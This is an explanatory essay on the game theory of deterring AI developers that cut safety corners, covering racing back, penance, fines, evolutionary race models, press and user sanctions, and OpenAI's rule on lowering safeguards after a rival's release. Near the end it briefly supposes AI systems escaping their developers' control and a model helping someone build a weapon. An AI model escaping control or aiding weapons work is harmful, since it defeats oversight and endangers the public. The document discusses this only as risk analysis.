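# Punishing an AI developer that cuts corners on safety when the obvious reprisal is to race faster

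## Why racing back is a weak threat

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers, or labs, compete for customers, staff and investors, and each gains by releasing a stronger model before its rivals. Tests for dangerous abilities take time, safeguards cost money, and publishing the full results gives critics evidence they can use. A developer *cuts corners* when, to save time or money, it trains or releases models with less testing, fewer safeguards or less disclosure than careful practice requires. It keeps the savings, but the added risk of a disaster also falls on the public and its competitors.

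In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, start from a problem with any such plan: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Fear of reprisal might stop the rival. The most obvious reprisal is *racing back*, which means answering a competitor's corner-cutting by speeding up and lowering one's own safeguards. A developer can do this without a court or other outside help. But racing back raises the danger for everyone, including the developer that does it, so the rival may not believe that anyone would go through with it.

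### Two developers, round after round

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each release a new model every round and choose each time between careful work and fast work. If both are careful, each earns 10 units. If only one races, it takes customers from the other and earns 16, while its careful rival earns 4. If both race, neither gains a lead and rushing lowers both their returns, so each earns 8. These commercial payoffs leave out the risk of a disaster. Each developer that races adds to that risk, which lowers *both* developers' expected payoffs by an amount *d*, so when both race, each expects to lose 2*d*.

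| Who races | Commercial payoffs | With *d* = 3 | With *d* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| One | 16 to the racer, 4 to its rival | 13 and 1 | 11 and −1 |
| Both | 8 each | 2 each | −2 each |

If the developers met only once, a careful rival could not respond, and at either value of *d* the lone racer would earn more than the 10 it would get from careful work. Repetition changes this because what a developer does in one round can affect how its rival treats it in the next. Each developer puts a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, on the next round. A payoff of 10 in that round is worth 10*w* now, a payoff of 10 in the round after that is worth 10*w*², and so on. The weight is low if the developer is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

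Suppose first that *d* = 3 and each developer announces that it will work carefully until the other races, and then race for ever. A developer that breaks this arrangement gains 3 at once (13 instead of 10) and loses 8 in every later round (2 instead of 10). The later losses are worth 8*w*/(1 − *w*) today, which equals or exceeds the gain if *w* is at least 3/11 (about 0.27). Most businesses that plan beyond the current product would meet that threshold.

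### When the victim would rather not race

The calculation assumes that the injured developer will carry out its threat. A threat is *credible* if the punisher would still have reason to carry it out after the offence. The threat to race back is credible at *d* = 3. If B has raced and seems likely to keep racing, A gets 1 by staying careful and 2 by racing too, so self-interest alone is enough to make A race back.

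At *d* = 5, a developer (B) still gains slightly by cutting corners alone, getting 11 instead of 10, while its victim (A) falls to −1. But racing back now lowers A's payoff further, to −2, because the added danger outweighs the value of the customers it recovers. Once B has raced and means to continue, A does better to put up with it. B can work this out in advance, so A's threat to race back is empty.

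Racing alone is tempting if 16 − *d* exceeds 10, which means *d* is below 6. Racing back is worthwhile for the victim only if 8 − 2*d* exceeds 4 − *d*, which means *d* is below 4. When *d* is between 4 and 6, a developer is still tempted to race alone, but the threat of racing back no longer deters it because the victim would be worse off carrying it out. Above 6, no developer wants to cut corners, whatever its rival does. The threat therefore fails in the part of the range needing a deterrent where racing is most dangerous.

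Real developers may also disagree about *d*, which weakens the threat further. A developer is more tempted to cut corners if it thinks the danger is small, and its rival is less inclined to race back if the rival thinks the danger is large. If B believes that *d* is 3 and knows that A believes it is 5, B expects to gain 3 from racing and has little reason to fear retaliation from A. A stronger reputation for concern about safety therefore makes a company's threat to race back less credible.

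Game theorists can make the threat credible even at *d* = 5. Suppose both developers race for one round after an offence and then return to careful work, but the round of racing starts again whenever either of them fails to take part. If A refuses to race back, it gains 1 now (−1 instead of −2) but loses 12 in the next round (−2 instead of 10), because both developers race again. A will therefore race back if its weight on the next round is at least 1/12. The arithmetic is sound, but A punishes B only because B would otherwise punish A for being lenient, and it is hard to see why a developer that had just cut corners would insist on its own punishment. According to a review of Eric van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), the usual proofs in this field also depend on punishing players who fail to punish.

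How much racing back hurts the punisher depends on where the danger comes from. In the example, every racer adds its own *d*. Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that the danger depends on how far the most capable model, whoever owns it, exceeds what safety research can handle. A developer that has fallen behind can then speed up without adding to the danger until it draws level, so catching up hurts it much less than it would in the example. In their model, the threat of a permanent race can hold two firms to a safe pace whenever each firm earns more if both pace themselves than if both race, provided that the rate of disaster stays below (1 − *g*)α. Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top speed of development, and α measures how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit.

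Above a cutoff of the same size, a race by everyone is no longer an equilibrium. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows, so it would not carry out a threat to race forever. Restraint can still survive at that level of danger because each firm has enough to lose from a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contains a comparable threshold in a model of competing countries. If a disaster would be harmful enough, the frontrunner does better to pause even while the other country races. Restraint has better prospects at high levels of danger in these two models than in the example, but in all three, an all-out race stops being a believable reprisal past some point.

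### Both sides gain by forgiving

At *d* = 3 the threat passed the credibility test because A, acting alone, did not want to back out. But A and B can talk to each other, and *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) examines what happens to such threats when players do.

Suppose B has raced once. Under the announced plan, both developers now race forever and get 2 in each round. Either can propose to overlook the offence and return to careful work, and neither has a reason to refuse, since both would then get 10 in each round. If B foresees this, it can expect 13 in the round when it races and 10 in each round after, a gain of 3 over never racing. It can repeat the offence whenever it likes, apologising each time. The developers need not meet, since a public statement by B that it will resume full testing may be enough to start the reconciliation.

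Farrell and Maskin's argument is partly about consistency. If A and B believed at the outset that they could both work carefully, a single offence gives them little reason to think they no longer can. A might refuse to forgive on principle because it sees where leniency would lead, and developers do have reputations to consider. But A would then give up 8 in every round while B kept offering to stop. Farrell and Maskin take a middle position on how much the past can bind the players. In their view, a past offence can determine which of several arrangements the players follow next, so punishment remains possible, but it can't lead them into an arrangement that is worse for both than another part of their own plan. Permanent mutual racing fails that requirement at any value of *d* in the example.

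### Penance

A punishment survives renegotiation only if the punisher would be sorry to give it up. Farrell and Maskin show that, for two patient players, this requires two conditions to hold while the punishment lasts. The injured player must do at least as well as under the original agreement, and the offender must do worse than under the agreement, even if it makes its best reply. Mutual racing fails the first condition because it leaves the injured developer worse off than the agreement did.

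The textbook solution is *penance*, in which the offender slows down for a time while the injured rival goes ahead, and then both return to careful practice. If the offender refuses to slow down, the penance starts again. Van Damme (1986, an early version of a 1989 article) showed that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the type of game that A and B play at *d* = 3, sufficiently patient players can use punishments that always benefit the punisher to sustain any outcome that harsher threats could sustain. Renegotiation then no longer undermines the threat, because the injured party does not want to renegotiate.

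At *d* = 5, the same scheme has the offender work carefully for one round while the victim races. The offender gets −1 and the victim gets 11. The victim would get only 10 by forgiving, so it will refuse any offer to do so. The offender gains 1 from the offence but loses 11 in the next round, so one round of punishment deters any developer whose weight on that round is at least 1/11. At *d* = 3, the offence is more tempting and the required weight rises to 1/3, slightly more than the weight needed when the punishment was permanent racing.

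Some people do behave like this, though only a minority. *It's Payback Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed an earlier laboratory experiment in which pairs of subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a seven in eight chance after each round that another would follow. It added penance, under the name "Payback", to a list of eleven strategies that the subjects might have been using. It estimated that 17% of subjects used Payback when actions were carried out without error, and between 7% and 15% did when the experimenters made some moves go wrong at random.

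The punishment works only if the offender, B, accepts its role and works carefully while the victim, A, races. In the table, B will do so at *d* = 5 if it is convinced that A is going to race, because −1 is better than −2. But A faces the same comparison, so if it is convinced that B will not stop racing, it does better by giving way. Each would like the other to be the careful one, but winning this contest brings too little to justify much of a fight. Suppose that A expects B to hold out for one round and then submit. By standing firm, A loses 1 in the first round (−2 instead of −1) and gains only 1 in the second (11 instead of the 10 it would get from returning to careful work). A therefore has a reason to persist only if doing so will prevent further offences.

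Penance also exposes the public to more danger, which the two players' own scores don't show. One developer is still racing during penance, so an offence in one round leads to a second round of extra danger. At *d* = 5, the combined payoff in a round of penance is 10, compared with 20 when both are careful. In a gentler version, the offender would hold back a release while its rival stays careful and picks up the customers. This would work like a fine and add no danger.

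### A fine, and who pays to impose it

A *targeted punishment* falls mainly on the offender and does not add to the shared danger. Let it be a loss *f*, which need not be money: it could be a cancelled contract or the departure of valued staff. Suppose that it arrives one round after the offence, with probability *p*, since some offences go undetected, and that otherwise both developers carry on with careful work. Racing gains the offender 6 − *d* and costs it *w* × *p* × *f* in expectation. The penalty therefore deters if

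*f* ≥ (6 − *d*) / (*w* × *p*).

With *d* = 5, a weight of 0.9 and an even chance of detection, the penalty *f* has to be at least 1/0.45, or about 2.22, which is less than a quarter of what a careful developer earns in a round. At *d* = 3 the minimum is 6.67. The required penalty falls as the danger grows because a reckless developer bears part of the danger itself, whereas the threat of racing back stops working as *d* rises. If only one offence in ten is detected, the penalty at *d* = 5 has to reach about 11, more than a careful developer earns in a whole round.

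The formula omits the punisher's own losses. A regulator has staff whose job is to impose penalties, but a rival developer must usually give something up to punish B, such as revenue from a partnership it ends, or legal fees and management time. Punishing B cannot recover what A has already lost from the offence (11 at *d* = 5), but it may improve B's later conduct. If it would prevent exactly one further offence, in the next round, A should be willing to accept a loss of up to 9.9 (0.9 times 11), well above the 2.22 penalty on B. With only one victim, then, the threat can still be credible if carrying it out involves a modest loss for A, as long as B's future behaviour depends on what A does now.

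The problem is harder when there are several victims. All of them benefit if B reforms, whoever carries out the reprisal, so each would prefer that another victim do it and bear the losses. International climate policy has a related problem. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance and could use trade restrictions to do so, but warned that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. A country that shuts out another's goods loses some trade of its own.

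One way around this is to have an intermediary impose the penalty. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that would arrange deals between AI labs to share computing power and data, and would charge a fee set to cover the extra risk of catastrophe that the cooperation creates. A lab that tried to bypass the broker would risk exclusion from profitable future deals. This penalty would fall on the offending lab without making any model less safe. However, it depends on the labs already valuing the broker's deals highly, and it deters only evasion of the broker, not careless development in general.

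### Bystanders, false alarms and last rounds

The analysis so far has assumed that there are only two developers, that each can see what the other does, and that the game has no foreseeable end. Each assumption makes the threat of racing back look stronger than it is.

Racing back also harms a third developer, C, that has been careful throughout. When B races, C bears an expected disaster loss of *d* along with everyone else, and when A races back, C bears that loss again. At *d* = 5 the reprisal adds 5 to C's expected loss, besides any customers it loses, whereas a fine on B would not harm C. Farrell and Maskin remark that punishment of this kind "may hurt the innocent as well as the guilty", and C has good reason to press A to forgive B. C may also have trouble telling the punisher from the offender, since both are now skipping tests. If C treats A's reprisal as a new offence and races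 too, one lapse will have led all three developers to race. (Evolutionary models of AI races cover the case of many developers.)

False alarms do damage even if nobody cheats. In the classic analysis, *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) modeled a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, and the price may drop because somebody has cheated or because demand is weak. The firms settle on a trigger price, and whenever the market falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period before resuming the agreement. In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out from time to time. The firms know that weak demand is to blame and take part anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they let a low price pass.

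In Green and Porter's illustration, which is close to estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the level that triggers a ten-week price war, so a war occurs about once a year. A cartel's customers gain when it breaks down, as shippers presumably did, but a period in which AI developers punish one another by racing has no such beneficiaries. Green and Porter's firms also have no better punishment available, because they sell an identical product in a single market and couldn't isolate a firm even if they suspected it of cheating.

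Careful work on AI is also hard to observe. When a rival releases a model two months early, it may have skipped its tests, or it may have found a faster way to train. Suppose that A and B, at *d* = 3, have agreed to race for ever after any apparent offence, and that in each round there is a 5% chance that honest conduct looks like an offence. On average their careful period will end after 20 rounds, with no one at fault. Bigoni and colleagues calculated how much such errors would reduce players' totals in the experiment they reanalysed. In the version with the highest reward for cooperation, two players who punished for ever could expect a total of 48 without errors, but only 19.6 if each player's move went wrong one time in eight. With penance, the same error rate reduced the total only to 38.8, because one round of compensation was normally enough to restore cooperation.

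Finally, a punishment can only happen if there is a later round. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of university teaching notes, gives the standard argument for a game with a known last round. Nobody can punish defection in that round, so both players defect. Cooperating in the round before then earns no reward, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. An uncertain end does less damage to cooperation, because the chance that the game continues becomes part of *w*. Suppose a developer gives the next round a weight of 0.9 if it happens, but believes there is a 30% chance that it will. Its effective weight is 0.27, just under the 3/11 (about 0.273) needed for the threat of permanent racing to work at *d* = 3.

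That belief is not far-fetched in an industry where some people expect the first company to build a sufficiently advanced system to gain a lasting lead. A prize for the winner also strengthens the temptation. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), safe development moved a player one step forward and unsafe development one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest received 100 units, while a single round paid at most 2.4. Over an average race of nine rounds, the prize was worth more than four times everything else a player could earn, and rivals had no chance to respond to a half-step gained in what turned out to be the last round.

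Secrecy also gives rivals less time to respond. Developers hold models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh find that over a middle range of danger, the prospect of a race deters firms from cheating only if this delay is short enough. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause agreed between two countries, where the reprisal for a secret advance is to restart development. Both countries keep installing computing power during the pause, and Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier if it began at once, but only 5.74 months if it began two years into the pause. Once the time needed drops below 6.89 months, in month 18.9 of the pause, the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance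 costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. Gan's numbers describe a scenario rather than a forecast, but the mechanism would also apply to companies that pause while their data centres keep growing.

### Five questions for any other punishment

Rivals, employees, customers and officials can also respond to a developer that cuts corners by criticising it publicly, leaving it, reporting it, cutting off its access to something it needs, or binding it to a joint slowdown. Whether any of these is a better threat than racing back depends on five questions.

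1. Does it hurt the offender? The loss has to exceed what the developer saved by cutting corners, after allowing for delay and for the chance of escape.
2. Does it add to the shared danger? If so, the punisher and the bystanders pay as well, and the people most worried about safety will be the least willing to use it.
3. Will the punisher carry it out? By the time the question arises the harm is done, the offender may be offering to reform, and somebody else might be persuaded to bear the cost.
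4. Can others see the offence, and see it in time? They also have to be able to tell it from bad luck or honest progress.
5. Can the punisher lift the penalty after the offender reforms? A developer that will suffer the same loss whatever it does next has no reason to go back to careful work.

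## What models of AI races find about punishment

The two developers in the earlier example worked out what each threat was worth to them. In evolutionary game theory, players instead follow fixed rules and copy whoever is doing well, and researchers simulate a population of these players to see which rules spread. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) used this method to model an AI race, and later papers by largely the same group added punishment and signed commitments.

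### A race with a prize at the end

Two developers compete over *W* rounds of work, and in each round each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE development. SAFE development costs *c* and moves a developer at speed 1. UNSAFE development avoids that cost and moves it at a speed *s* greater than 1, so a developer that always chooses UNSAFE finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. In each round the two divide a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a much larger prize *B*, which they split equally if they tie.

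Unsafe work carries two risks. With probability *p* in each round, others find out and nobody uses the product, so the developer earns nothing and a safe rival takes the whole market. A developer that works unsafely throughout also faces a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, a developer's payoff in one round, before any disaster or final prize, is as follows.

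| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Formula | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | *b*/2 − *c* | 1 | 1 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | (1 − *p*)*b*/(*s* + 1) + *pb* − *c* | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | (1 − *p*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | (1 − *p*²)*b*/2 | 2 | 1.5 |

If nobody ever detects unsafe work, a developer earns more by working unsafely, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones earn 1 each, because the market is the same size but the unsafe pair saves the cost of precautions. If a safe developer responds to an unsafe rival by racing too, the rival's income falls from 2.4 to 2, which is still double what it would have earned if neither had raced. Only the risk of disaster can make mutual racing worse than mutual safety. The safe developer cannot use that risk to punish its rival, because in the basic model each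 developer's risk depends only on its own conduct.

Once the probability of detection, *p*, exceeds 7/12 (about 58%), an unsafe developer with a safe rival earns less than 1. Above about 43%, a developer whose rival is racing earns more by staying safe than by racing back, because it has the market to itself whenever the rival is caught.

### How a strategy spreads

The simulated population has 100 developers, each with one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or *copycat*, which starts safe and then repeats its rival's previous move. A developer sometimes compares its average payoff with that of another developer picked at random, and the larger the other's lead, the more likely it is to adopt the other's strategy. At the setting Han and colleagues used in most of their calculations, the chance of switching is 50% if the two payoffs are equal and 73% if the other's is 10 higher.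 Developers also try strategies at random, but so rarely that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The model's output is the share of time that the whole population spends on each strategy.

When the prize is much larger than the income from the market, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33 at *s* = 1.5. But safe conduct spreads more easily than unsafe conduct only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78 at the same *s*. The 3 appears because, in an evenly mixed population, an unsafe developer wins on average three times as large a share of the prize as a safe one. An unsafe developer wins all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

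Han and colleagues call the range between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone, where everyone would gain if all developers worked safely but unsafe development takes over anyway. They call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone, because unsafe development gives the higher average payoff there.

### What copying the offender achieves

In a short race in the dilemma zone, with 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000, *r* = 0.6 and no detection, the model's formulas give two safe developers an average of 51 per round and two unsafe ones 30.8. An unsafe developer averages 60.96 against a rival that is always safe and 60.80 against a copycat. The copycat starts racing in the second round, when it is already behind, so the offender still finishes first and takes the whole prize. Retaliation recovers only some market income, raising the copycat's own average from 0.6 to about 2, so the threat is credible but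 barely reduces the offender's average. Adding copycats to the population did not change the outcome of short races.

In a race of a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so market income determines which strategy does best, and losing the first round hardly matters. Han and colleagues found that safe developers and copycats both outperformed unsafe ones in long races at *r* = 0.6. Against unsafe rivals, copycats did better than always-safe developers when detection was rare and worse when it was common. With no detection, the formulas imply that copycats spread more easily than unsafe developers once *r* exceeds 0.25, while always-safe developers do so only once *r* exceeds 0.64.

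Part of that advantage exists because the formulas apply the disaster risk to the always-unsafe developer but not to the copycat that switches to unsafe work to match it. If the copycat ran the same risk, its threshold would rise from 0.25 to about 0.50. Racing back would still help in a long race, but much less.

### Slowing the offender down

The follow-up by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, models a different kind of punisher. This developer always works safely, but after a rival's unsafe move it gives up an amount *a* of its own speed to reduce the rival's speed by *h*. The paper's examples are reporting the rival's misconduct to the authorities or the media and refusing to collaborate with it. The penalty has a fixed size, however often the rival offends.

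If the punishment costs both sides the same amount of speed (*a* = *h*), punishers spread more easily than unsafe developers when *r* exceeds 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*n*). Here *n* is the number of rounds the offender needs to finish, equal to (*W* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*). For *s* = 1.5 and *W* = 100, this gives:

| Speed lost by each | Punisher's speed | Offender's speed | Safety spreads if *r* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
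| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | no progress | no progress | 0.33 |

The strongest sanction restores safety throughout the dilemma zone, even though it harms the punisher as much as the offender. Han and colleagues note that this is unusual, since punishment in standard cooperation games helps only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender.

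The reason is that simulated developers copy whoever has the best average score per round, so a delay counts as a heavy penalty. When each side loses 1 unit of speed, the punisher stops moving and the offender still wins the entire prize, but takes 198 rounds instead of 67. A real company might care much less about the delay if its rival had stopped moving.

Punishing also hurts the punisher. While it stands still, it pays for precautions and sells nothing, so it loses 1 per round, when it could earn 0.6 by working safely without punishing anyone or 2 by racing back. A developer that reconsidered after the offence would therefore drop the punishment. Punishers in the simulation follow their rule regardless, but they can still become less common. Once every developer is safe, punishers earn the same as safe developers that never punish, so the population can drift towards the latter, and then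 unsafe developers return. The simulated population repeats this cycle many times.

Some sanctions slow the punisher less and the offender more. If the punisher loses only 0.3 in speed and the offender loses 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the offender at 0.5, so the punisher overtakes the offender and wins the prize. Such sanctions sharply reduce unsafe work in the dilemma zone, but they also suppress it in the innovation zone, which Han and colleagues count as over-regulation. However, their standard for acceptable risk is loose. At *s* = 1.5, the innovation zone includes risks of up to one in three that a developer loses everything, and their measure of social welfare averages the developers' payoffs without counting the public. If it included harm to outsiders, far less of the suppressed innovation would look harmless.

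Han and colleagues also tried rewards, in which a safe developer gives up some speed to help another safe one. Rewards did not suppress innovation, but developers that accepted help and never gave it always did better than the helpers. In the dilemma zone, punishment worked at least as well as rewards, except when rewards slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient a lot. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a related bargain, in which the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. If the laggard broke the pact, the leader could presumably stop sharing, which would be a targeted punishment.

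### Punishing only those who signed

Over-regulation arises in the model because punishers punish every unsafe developer, whatever the level of risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) lets developers first decide whether to sign a mutual promise to work safely. The promise holds only if both sign, and signing slightly lowers a developer's payoff in each round. A developer that signs and then cheats loses speed, but one that refuses to sign can work unsafely without penalty.

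The population now contains five strategies. Two refuse to sign the commitment, one working safely and the other unsafely. Of the three that sign, one cheats by working unsafely, one works safely but never punishes, and one works safely and punishes cheats. Han and colleagues compared efficient punishment (*a* = 0.3, *h* = 1) with inefficient punishment (*a* = 1, *h* = 1). In both cases, unsafe developers that had not signed dominated at low risk, punishers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe developers that had not signed at high risk. Adding commitments removed the over-regulation that efficient punishment caused on its own. When punishment was inefficient, commitments made unsafe work rarer in the dilemma zone, though some cheats survived. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, so that competitors lost no speed by punishing each other. A weaker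 penalty, however, did less to improve safety in the dilemma zone.

A developer that wants to cut corners can decline to sign the agreement, so something else has to make refusal unattractive. In the main version of the model, punishers race back by working unsafely whenever a rival won't commit. This denies the refuser an easy victory, but it brings back the reprisal that the agreement was meant to replace. Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a version where these players stay safe even when a rival won't commit, so the benefit of commitments may not depend on racing back.

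### Why caution and haste can both be catching

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) again models firms that calculate their choices, as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

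If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too, according to an account of the research by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). This is partly because a rival that shifts resources from speed to safety is less likely to finish soon, which gives the others more time, and its victory would be less dangerous, which gives them less reason to prevent it. By the same logic, racing in response to a developer that cuts corners should give it a reason to go even faster.

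More firms make the race riskier in this model because a larger share of the industry's fixed pool of resources goes to speed. A firm's own precautions matter most if it is the one to build AGI, which becomes less likely as rivals multiply. Han and colleagues' evolutionary model gives a similar result for short races. The dilemma zone expands as teams join because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that will win. But the result depends on how the race is modeled. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, finds that extra competitors make everyone *less* reckless. All players in that model choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player's incentives determine which levels can last. If that is right, penalties that restrain only the more cautious developers would achieve nothing.

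In the 2026 model, firms in a market above a critical size also keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Asked why, Dziuda replied, "Because other firms are racing." To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI brings a 20% chance of a catastrophe that means a loss of 100 for every firm, and otherwise a prize of 10 for whichever firm builds it. Two equally matched firms would each expect 4 from the prize and −20 from the catastrophe, for a total of −16. A firm that drops out while its rival carries on just as dangerously expects −20. Neither firm therefore gains by dropping out alone, although both would be better off if neither built AGI.

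A threat to race is a weak deterrent in that situation, because the rivals are already racing and each firm has taken this into account. The model is also static, as Fudenberg and Koh point out in another paper, so firms choose once and cannot retaliate later. A binding commitment made in advance can help, as can a rule that applies to everyone. The Harris School of Public Policy quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support regulation because common constraints ease the pressure to sacrifice safety.

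In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In some markets with few competitors, better-funded firms are safer because they can afford more precautions. A targeted penalty that takes money or computing power from an offender might therefore also reduce its spending on safety.

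### Punishment by the press and by users

Users can punish a developer by refusing its products, which does not add to the shared danger. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulates a population of developers that make safe or unsafe products and a population of users who adopt or refuse them. Some users always adopt, some never do, and others follow one of two news outlets. The careful outlet judges a developer correctly with probability *q*, but consulting it reduces the user's payoff. The other outlet is free but right only half the time.

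The careful outlet influences a developer only to the extent that users follow it. If a share *g* of users do so and the outlet is right with probability *q*, safety is the more profitable choice in the model when *g*(2*q* − 1) is greater than the cost of safety as a fraction of the income from an adoption. Suppose safety costs a quarter of that income. The outlet must then be right more than 62.5% of the time if everyone follows it, and more than 75% if half do. If only a quarter do, even perfect reporting cannot make safety more profitable. Mistakes also punish developers that were safe, because users who follow an outlet that is right 90% of the time refuse one safe product in ten.

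When nearly all products are safe, users do better to adopt everything without paying for news about safety, and when nearly all are unsafe, to adopt nothing. They therefore have reason to pay for careful reporting only while safe and unsafe products are both common. In simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, the press could sustain high levels of safe development and adoption, but cooperation collapsed if reports were too unreliable or if either the news or safety cost too much.

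In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly, and some play tit-for-tat, basing their willingness to adopt its systems on how it has treated them. An institution also penalises developers that release unsafe systems. Strong penalties make safe development more attractive in the long run, but unsafe strategies can persist or even dominate if enforcement is weak. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) treats regulators as a separate population, alongside users, developers and commentators. It builds on an earlier result from the same line of research, in which safe development required users to base their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were.

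Users can credibly threaten to abandon a product that has let them down, but this threat works less well against the dangers that most worry people about advanced AI. In the media model, an unsafe product harms the user who adopts it, but an AI system that helps a stranger build a weapon may still serve its other customers well. Those customers would lose something by giving it up, and each of them can leave the boycott to the others.

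### Observation, cost and evidence

The evolutionary race models assume that a developer sees its rival's last move without error. The probability *p* is the chance that the market finds out, and a copycat or a punisher responds either way. False alarms, which did so much damage to permanent punishments in the earlier example, therefore do not arise. The press models allow for mistakes, but their users need only a verdict on a finished product, not a view of work inside the company.

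*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines delays in detection more closely. A firm in this model can stop development but never restart it, so it cannot respond to its rival by resuming the race. It has more reason to stop if it expects its rival to see this and stop too. If firms observe each other instantly, both stop before the technology passes a definite limit. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. If each firm thinks it sufficiently likely that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

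Most of the models also fix in advance what must be given up to punish. A punisher loses a set amount of speed, a reader pays a set amount for the news, and an outside institution punishes without the competitors giving up anything to make it happen. None of them has to put together a legal case or win over a board of directors, and punishers in the race models can always slow a rival if they accept the loss of speed themselves. It is uncertain whether a real developer has any such power over another.

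None of these models of punishment has parameters estimated from the behavior of real developers. Han and colleagues said they built a theoretical model because accessible data on the AI race was lacking. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to real magnitudes by computing the incentives to race over a calibrated period of rapid AI progress. It separates the effect of impatience from the effects of the shared danger and the contest for the prize. However, its calibration does not cover how a developer would respond to punishment.

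## Company rules that respond to a rival's safeguards

Developers in the evolutionary models follow fixed rules, and real developers publish something a little like them in their *safety frameworks*, policies that list the dangers the company tests for and the safeguards it will apply. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both used these policies to explain how they might respond to a less careful competitor. Of the rules developers have published, these come closest to a public statement that a company would race back.

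### OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its models for three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model with "High" capability in any of these areas needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create an unprecedented kind of threat, also needs them during development. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

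One section deals with a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
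4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a careless release by another company raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If anyone can get help with a weapon from another company's model, a refusal from ChatGPT prevents less harm.

The third condition rules out much of what a developer would do to race back. In the two-developer example, a second racer always adds to the danger. OpenAI could meet the condition only if a second poorly protected system added little to the harm the first had already made possible. That may be true of weapons advice that people can already get from a rival. It is much less plausible for AI systems that might escape their developers' control, because each one adds a separate chance of failure.

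OpenAI says the fourth condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. Two developers with the same rule could not keep lowering each other's safeguards, since only the more careful one may relax, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the other's. In a larger group, however, every developer may relax to just above the level of the least careful one. The condition also compares safeguards rather than danger, so a company with a more capable model, or many more users, could have stronger safeguards than its rival and still cause more harm.

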